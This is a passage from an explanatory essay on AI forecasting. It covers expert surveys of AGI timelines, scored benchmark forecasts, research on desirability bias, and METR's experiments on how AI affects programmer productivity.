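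Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers know the most about the newest systems but also have the most to gain from optimism about them, so it isn't clear whether including more of them would make the survey more accurate. Grace says the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates. She defends collecting them because governments have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

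### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

These dates are for a commercially available AI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked panelists when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, asking them to assume that this would happen before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%.

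Anyone who quotes 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is therefore leaving out the other 20%. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives rough unconditional ones:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 by linear interpolation between the last two rows. This date is approximate because medians from separate questions may not combine exactly.

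LEAP's date is much later than the AI Impacts date of 2042. This is surprising because LEAP describes, on most readings, the easier achievement. It leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, while AI Impacts asks about every task and requires machines to be cheaper. LEAP's panelists also answered more than a year later, after considerable further progress. Part of the difference may be that LEAP requires a product on sale and recognition by a majority of the panel, whereas AI Impacts asks only when the technology will be feasible. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

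LEAP has the advantage of repeating questions with the same people, so a change in the results can't come from a change in the sample. In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved closer to the experts, but both changes were small given how much AI systems improved in the nine months between the surveys.

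#### A disputed question

Another LEAP question asked which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. Critics objected that people who expected much less progress had no suitable option, and that calling this scenario "slow" would encourage people to think of large advances as normal. A researcher at the institute replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The answers can be interpreted that way, but the labels may still have influenced them.

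The critics also found that the institute had mistakenly presented its results as probabilities, when it had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster who expects 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were barely confident of that figure or almost certain of it, so the answer doesn't measure how likely they think slow progress is. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed this, both in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's public announcement, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

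The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree. But the answers still depend on panelists' guesses about each other as well as about AI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will dispute its arrival for a decade should answer 2045.

### Why dates move

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while measured capability rose. For example, METR's time horizon for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, from 1.5 to just over 3 hours. If forecasters followed only the measurements, we would expect their dates to move earlier.

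Some of the delay may come simply from time passing. A forecaster who gives an event the same chance every year has to move the median a year later for each year in which it doesn't happen, as in the example of the missing insight. Forecasters can also move their dates later while a measure is rising, if they expected it to rise faster. And the group of people forecasting on Metaculus changes over time, so the median can change without anyone changing their mind.

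The wording of the question probably matters as well. It requires a single system to pass a demanding kind of Turing test, answer a set of language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Turing test is modelled on the Loebner Prize, a competition that no longer takes place. Developers have little reason to put one system through all four tests, so forecasters may be predicting when somebody will bother to do so. The date could then move later even if every forecaster had become more impressed with AI.

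Parts of the AI safety community moved their dates sharply earlier in November 2026, after METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as now expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027. It also reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't judge how much the findings should change forecasts.

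In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of these changes but complained that many should have come months earlier, since AI companies had already described their internal pace. The complaint relies on the principle that forecasters who expect new evidence to make them choose an earlier date next year should choose an earlier one now, so a careful forecaster's future revisions should be unpredictable. The AI Impacts median has moved earlier in every round since 2016, which is what we would see if researchers were reacting too slowly. But there have been only three such moves, and a run of surprising news would produce the same pattern.

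The new dates also refer to different milestones. In the same post, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. LEAP's experts gave dates for a product that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and that most of the panel recognises as AGI. AI research is one of those occupations, so AI could automate it well before the rest. How much earlier depends on whether automated research would speed up progress everywhere else, and the people who give the earliest dates generally expect that it would.

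## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Nobody can yet score experts' predicted dates for human-level AI, but many narrower forecasts have reached their deadlines. Since 2021, several groups have collected predictions of AI progress one to three years ahead, mostly of benchmark scores, and compared them with what happened. The best-known results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI. But the evidence comes from a small number of outcomes, some of which appear in more than one exercise, so it is unclear how far this holds in general.

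### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test vision. One requires a system to recognise what is happening in videos, and the other to classify images that somebody has subtly altered to fool it. These were the results after the first year:

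| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was slower than forecast on the altered images and faster on the other three benchmarks. The results on MATH and MMLU were above the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely to contain them.

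The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they did not expect a system to pass 50% until 2025. Even that seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt at the time. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do.

Google published the record-breaking result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score on MATH was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress by about 6 points instead of underestimating it by 38. They would still have been wrong about the next three years, but anyone who scored only the first deadline would have drawn the opposite conclusion about their bias.

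Low pay may have contributed to the poor forecasts. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and they had no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, which Minerva reached four years early.

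A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier scores would probably have missed the jump too, because MATH was new and researchers had published results for only a couple of models. Past cases from other benchmarks might have helped more. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. A forecaster who knew of such cases had reason to give a much wider range for MATH, though LAMBADA is easy to pick out in hindsight.

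#### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for MATH and MMLU a year ahead. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the actual results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their range for MMLU was again far too low. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models could have reached 74.2%.

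Steinhardt looked at overall trends, but he also listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how much each would add. He allowed up to 10 points for better prompting, about 5 for extra training on mathematical text, and a few for a larger model. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. The actual gain was somewhat larger, and most of it came from the kinds of improvement he had listed, although he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. The match between his list and the actual sources is better evidence of understanding than the score alone. However, he had just learned from Minerva's results how fast scores could rise, and two results are too few to establish skill.

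The exercise also changed his opinion of experts. In 2022 he had judged, mainly from informal conversations, that AI researchers were even more pessimistic about progress than Hypermind's forecasters. A year later he found that experts who wrote down numerical forecasts did better than generalists. People who choose to publish forecasts may be unusually good at making them, but he suspected that the effort of producing a number also helped. Researchers' casual remarks are therefore a poor guide to what they would forecast carefully.

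Even a forecast of a benchmark score can be hard to settle, because people may disagree about which tools the model is allowed to use. In August 2023, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code had scored 84.3% on MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's results objected that mathematics competitions of this kind ban calculators, and that a comment on Metaculus had excluded such tools in early 2022. Another reader could find no such rule in the question itself. The result for that summer could differ by 15 points depending on whether the scorer allowed these tools.

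### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters failed to agree about the risk of extinction provides a larger test. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that then occurred:

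| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva, which came out shortly before the first forecasts were due. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had until October to learn about Minerva and their final forecasts were still lower than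 the experts'.

#### Errors in the other direction

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

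Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' better results may be due as much to specialists' general optimism about their own subject as to their knowledge of AI. This is hard to judge from only two fields, but the climate results are a good reason not to assume that the more optimistic group in a field is better informed.

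Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average accuracy was about that of a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

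#### Simple rules did as well as people

Individual forecasters failed to beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both. Since the comparison pools all 38 questions, it doesn't show whether trend extrapolation also beat people on AI. The no-change forecast almost certainly did not do well on the AI benchmarks, because people expected scores to rise and they rose by even more. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence for trusting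 any particular AI trend.

#### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about catastrophe. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, and none was statistically significant.

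This result neither supports nor refutes the argument that the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk must be too low because they underestimated AI progress. The same is true of the opposite argument, that worried experts are poor forecasters. The participants' accuracy scores depended on questions about energy and weapons as well as AI, and 38 questions may measure individual skill too roughly to reveal a modest link between skill and risk estimates. Someone who was quite wrong about when AI would win a mathematics medal could also still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

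More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a tiny difference in the superforecasters' favour. If he has, both groups will score very badly, at 0.98 and 0.83. Either result will be only weak evidence of which group understands AI better.

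### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's forecasters included many people with no special interest in AI, but the AI 2025 survey attracted a very different group. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If strong beliefs about AI distort short-term forecasts, these people should have predicted too much progress.

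On benchmarks, they mostly didn't. Epoch AI gives these median forecasts and results, with the starting scores including OpenAI's o3 model, which was new at the time:

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
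| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI suspects that many relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because high scores would suggest their systems could be used for attacks.

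About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. That is close to the ideal 80%, but all these people were predicting the same five numbers, so different results on a couple of benchmarks would have changed the figure a lot. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that people were overconfident when he scored their answers to his own AI forecasting questions, so the good calibration in this survey may not carry over to others.

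People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores, at least on FrontierMath, than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one of them thinks high scores mean little outside the benchmark.

#### Faulty benchmarks

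SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the survey's forecasters overestimated progress, and faults in the benchmark may explain why. Epoch AI at first doubted this, because earlier analyses had put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An excellent programmer could therefore have scored around 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

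An accurate forecast can also involve this kind of luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Forecasters who predicted 40% on the original version came within a point of the result, but the same systems might have scored quite differently on a version without those errors. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, while Epoch AI's later test of the model gave about 19%.

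#### Revenue and public concern

The survey's forecasters did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the growth they expected, a factor of 3.4, to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

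By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% the year before. Epoch AI suggests that people who work on a technology tend to overestimate how much others think about it.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. These are only three outcomes, though, and they depended on how OpenAI applied its own rules as well as on what the models could do.

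Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third out of the 421. When she reviewed her answers, she found she had done reasonably well on the danger ratings and somewhat overestimated public concern. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, almost the same as the median. Enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the direction of these errors, because people who thought AI might transform or destroy the world still expected its developers to earn about half of what they did.

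### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra made a new set of predictions in January 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecast for the time horizon on software tasks was already clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She decided that this prediction had failed after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, but when she looked more closely, the failure was less clear than she had thought.

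Members of the LEAP panel also underestimated AI progress. They predicted that AI systems would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but systems have already reached 33%.

These are real misses, but scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates the share that were too low. If a panel predicts a best score of 14% for December and a system reaches 33% in the summer, the forecast is already wrong. A forecast of 60% can't be judged too high until December, because scores may still rise. A list of the 2026 forecasts that have already failed will therefore consist mostly of underestimates, even if just as many forecasts turn out to be too high by the end of the year.

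### Exercises that found no consistent lean

Metaculus has run tournaments with a wider range of AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tested whether the crowd's forecasts were biased. For each question, it calculated the percentile of the crowd's final forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, a tenth of true values should fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. The true values were consistent with this pattern, so there was no evidence that the crowd had over- or underestimated AI progress.

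Pooling questions in this way could hide errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that were too low for benchmarks and too high for something else. The result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that people always underestimate AI. When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong, and the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. There was also no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than forecasts under a year ahead, although errors in technology cost forecasts grow steadily with lead time.

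The 2016 AI Impacts survey allows a longer test, because researchers gave dates not only for human-level AI but also for narrower achievements, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* compared the narrower forecasts with what AI could do several years later. Guessing at random among the survey's three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) would give an expected Brier score of about 0.36. The researchers did better than that, and their forecasts showed no obvious tendency to be too early or too late.

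The results depend heavily on which achievements the scorer counts, however, and readers disputed several. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players of the video game StarCraft II, but not the very best. One judgement that AI could translate as well as a bilingual person relied on a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Changing a handful of such decisions could make the researchers look too cautious or too optimistic.

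AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with the same wording. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that only 45 of about 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so comparing the two rounds is weak evidence of whether individual researchers learn from their mistakes.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that includes predictions for the following year, has a record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its predictions usually say that something will happen within 12 months, so a miss usually means events moved more slowly than predicted. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so we can't say whether 33 out of 69 is good. A well-informed forecaster who makes bold predictions can miss more often than someone who knows less but predicts only near-certainties.

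### How many separate surprises there were

The exercises involved hundreds of people but far fewer independent outcomes. Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and the Metaculus forecasts he compared were for the same two benchmarks. Forecasters in both the contest and the tournament greatly underestimated how fast language models would improve in 2022 and 2023, although the Metaculus crowd largely avoided this error. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI 2025 survey also tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same abilities.

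The four AI outcomes in the tournament show how much this matters. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of all four happening of:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' forecasts implied about 1 in 500. Chances that small would suggest that both groups had badly misunderstood AI. If an olympiad gold instead guaranteed the other three outcomes, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The truth is somewhere in between, and at 8.6% the experts' result would be no more than moderately bad luck.

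The largest benchmark misses came from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, and the forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Forecasters may have learned to expect rapid progress. But the later forecasts also came from different people, and those in the AI 2025 survey were unusually confident about AI from the start. They were also predicting only a year ahead, whereas most of the outcomes in the tournament were two or three years away. Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if the same people made forecasts at several lead times.

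Correcting a forecast simply by raising it is risky. Suppose someone had concluded from the 2022 results that forecasters always underestimate progress, and had doubled every gain predicted in the AI 2025 survey. Two forecasts would have improved: Cybench would have gone from 62% to 89%, against a result of 82%, and revenue from $16 billion to about $27 billion. But the FrontierMath forecast would have gone from almost exact to 15 points too high. The OSWorld forecast would have risen from 60% to about 96%, further from the result of 72.6%, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have reached an impossible 104%.

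## Whether hopes, fears and interests move AI forecasts

People who say that AI forecasts mainly reflect the forecaster usually have one of four mechanisms in mind. Forecasters may expect something because they want it or because they dread it. They may gain money or approval by stating a forecast, whether or not they believe it. The people who forecast AI may also hold unusual views to begin with, which can skew the average forecast even if nobody distorts their own. Paying for accuracy should help with people who state forecasts they don't believe. It may do little for those whose hopes or fears have shaped what they believe, and it doesn't add the views of people who never took part.

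A forecast alone is rarely enough to identify whether hope, fear or interest influenced it. An investor in an AI company and someone who thinks AGI will kill everyone may both predict "AGI by 2030", though the investor would welcome it and the other would dread it. A critic who infers from the date alone that the forecaster wants it to be true is assuming the bias that the evidence is supposed to show.

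### Wanting an outcome

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. It seems to be widespread. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But this doesn't prove that the wish caused the expectation, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) note in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. Voters may have learned something about a candidate that made them both like him and expect him to win, or they may have come to support the candidate they thought would win. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control what people want.

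Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 research reports on experiments that varied whether people wanted an outcome they couldn't control, to see if this changed what they expected. Many used the same card game. The experimenter tells players what share of a pack is picture cards and whether drawing one will win or lose them a point, then asks whether they expect to draw one. The game was first played in 1951, with children. When a tenth of the cards were picture cards, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect was much smaller when adults played a repeat of the game, as 61% expected a picture card if it would win them a point and 48% did if it would lose them one.

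Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 samples of adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. Someone who predicted an unwanted card 40% of the time would therefore predict a wanted one 60% of the time. But when experimenters asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the pooled difference was only 0.01 standard deviations. A player who knows that half the cards are picture cards knows the chance is 50%, whatever she hopes, but if she has to answer yes or no, she may predict the outcome she wants.

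The chance of AGI by 2040 can't be calculated the way the chance of drawing a particular card can, so experiments on less artificial events are more relevant. There were only seven of these, on events such as darts contests and trivia quizzes. In the five that Krizan and Windschitl could pool, wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and the results varied a lot. In one experiment, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances on easy quiz topics but too pessimistic about hard ones.

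Krizan and Windschitl also had a theoretical reason to expect predictions to be less biased than other judgements. People know that the outcome may prove them wrong, and they don't want to be disappointed. This restraint is probably weaker when the predicted outcome is decades away.

The wishes in these experiments were also weak. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011, *Hope Over Experience*) suspected that a $5 prize doesn't make people want something badly enough, so they studied American football fans. Every week of the 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and winning margin of each game, and earned more for accuracy. Among the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys, favourite teams won exactly half their games on average, but in every week fans picked them to win at least 60% of the time. After allowing for bookmakers' expectations, the quality of the teams and how well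 fans knew them, a fan was still about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was her favourite.

The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Over the same period, the fans got better at telling which games their own team would win, although the margins they predicted didn't show this improvement. Experience can therefore make forecasts more informative without removing their bias. The bias was largest when the outcome was most uncertain. When bookmakers gave a team an even chance, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time.

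Picking a winner is a yes-or-no prediction, the kind that wishes influenced most in the card game. But the predicted margins showed the same bias, so the fans weren't just breaking ties in their team's favour. Some may have been expressing loyalty rather than belief, though the bias also extended to teams they merely liked. According to *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on desirability bias, these findings and experiments that randomly assign which outcome people want have eased the doubts that Krizan and Windschitl raised.

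AI forecasters often have strong wishes, face a very uncertain outcome and get much less feedback than football fans, so any desirability bias they have should be large. We can't infer its size from the football study, or whether a given forecaster wants AI to progress quickly or slowly.

### Fearing an outcome

The best experimental evidence suggests that dread can make people less likely to expect the worst, although critics of worried forecasters often claim the reverse. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to recognise visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were worse at identifying these patterns, especially when they were hard to make out. The prospect of winning money had no such effect, so the researchers concluded that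 negative emotions were an important cause. Rewarding accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

If fear affected AI forecasts the same way, people who dread AI would underestimate it. But participants in these experiments were looking at a pattern in front of them and could do nothing about the shock. Someone who campaigns against a danger has a reason to pay attention to signs of it, so fear may affect their forecasts differently.

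In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Either a general tendency to expect disaster or a considered view that civilisation is fragile would produce this pattern. But the participants who were most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, which is hard to explain if fear was distorting how they saw AI progress.

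### Underestimating growth without a motive

A forecaster can err in one direction simply by getting the arithmetic wrong. One example is exponential growth bias, which the Foundation for American Innovation calls "exponential blindness" and blames for guesses that are too low. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth didn't improve their answers.

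Extending exponential growth in a straight line underestimates it. For example, after 1, 2, 4 and 8, someone who keeps adding the latest increase, 4, expects 12 next, while continued doubling gives 16. Five steps after the 8, the two methods give 28 and 256.

The people who underestimated Wagenaar and Sagaria's numbers had no reason to hope or fear anything about them, so complacency isn't the only possible explanation when forecasters underestimate AI. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain every underestimate either. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so they can't grow exponentially for long, and a forecaster who uses a formula doesn't have to imagine the growth. The bias should matter most for unaided guesses, several years ahead, about quantities with no upper limit. The AI 2025 survey's forecasts of company revenue were also too low, but they looked only one year ahead, so a wrong guess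 about the growth rate explains them just as well.

### What programmers believed about their own speed

METR has run the most careful test of whether people can judge how useful AI is to them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, task by task, whether they could use it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025. The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

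change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

They also described the experiment to outside experts and paid them for accurate predictions of the result. These were the average answers, with the last column showing what each would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Change in time | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
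| 54 machine learning experts, prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Everyone expected AI to save time, but the tasks took longer with it. Even after finishing, the programmers thought it had saved them time. Their estimates were biased in one direction, like the football fans', but still tracked fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

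An interest in AI's success doesn't explain the outside experts' error well. Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI companies, while the economists were mostly academics, yet their predictions were almost identical. Both groups also had good reason to expect a speed-up, because earlier experiments had found one, and a neutral reader of that research would have been wrong about METR's result too. In one experiment, AI cut the time needed to write a simple web server by 56%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues reported that AI shortened a complex task by about 21% for 96 Google engineers, though with a wide margin of error.

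The programmers' later belief is harder to excuse, because they had just done the work. Some said AI made the work easier, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. That would be a bias, but they could have it without wanting AI to succeed.

The slowdown may have been largely due to the setting. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with high standards and many unwritten conventions. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or later models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the true effect could have been small.

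#### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people who expected to gain most from AI had become unwilling to work without it.

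Some programmers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI system was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken.

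An experiment can miss a large effect if programmers leave out some tasks. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the tasks they submit and 50% on the 30% of tasks they hold back. If all tasks are equally long, the true saving is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%, but the experiment measures 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, estimates a 20% speed-up after adjusting for selection, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

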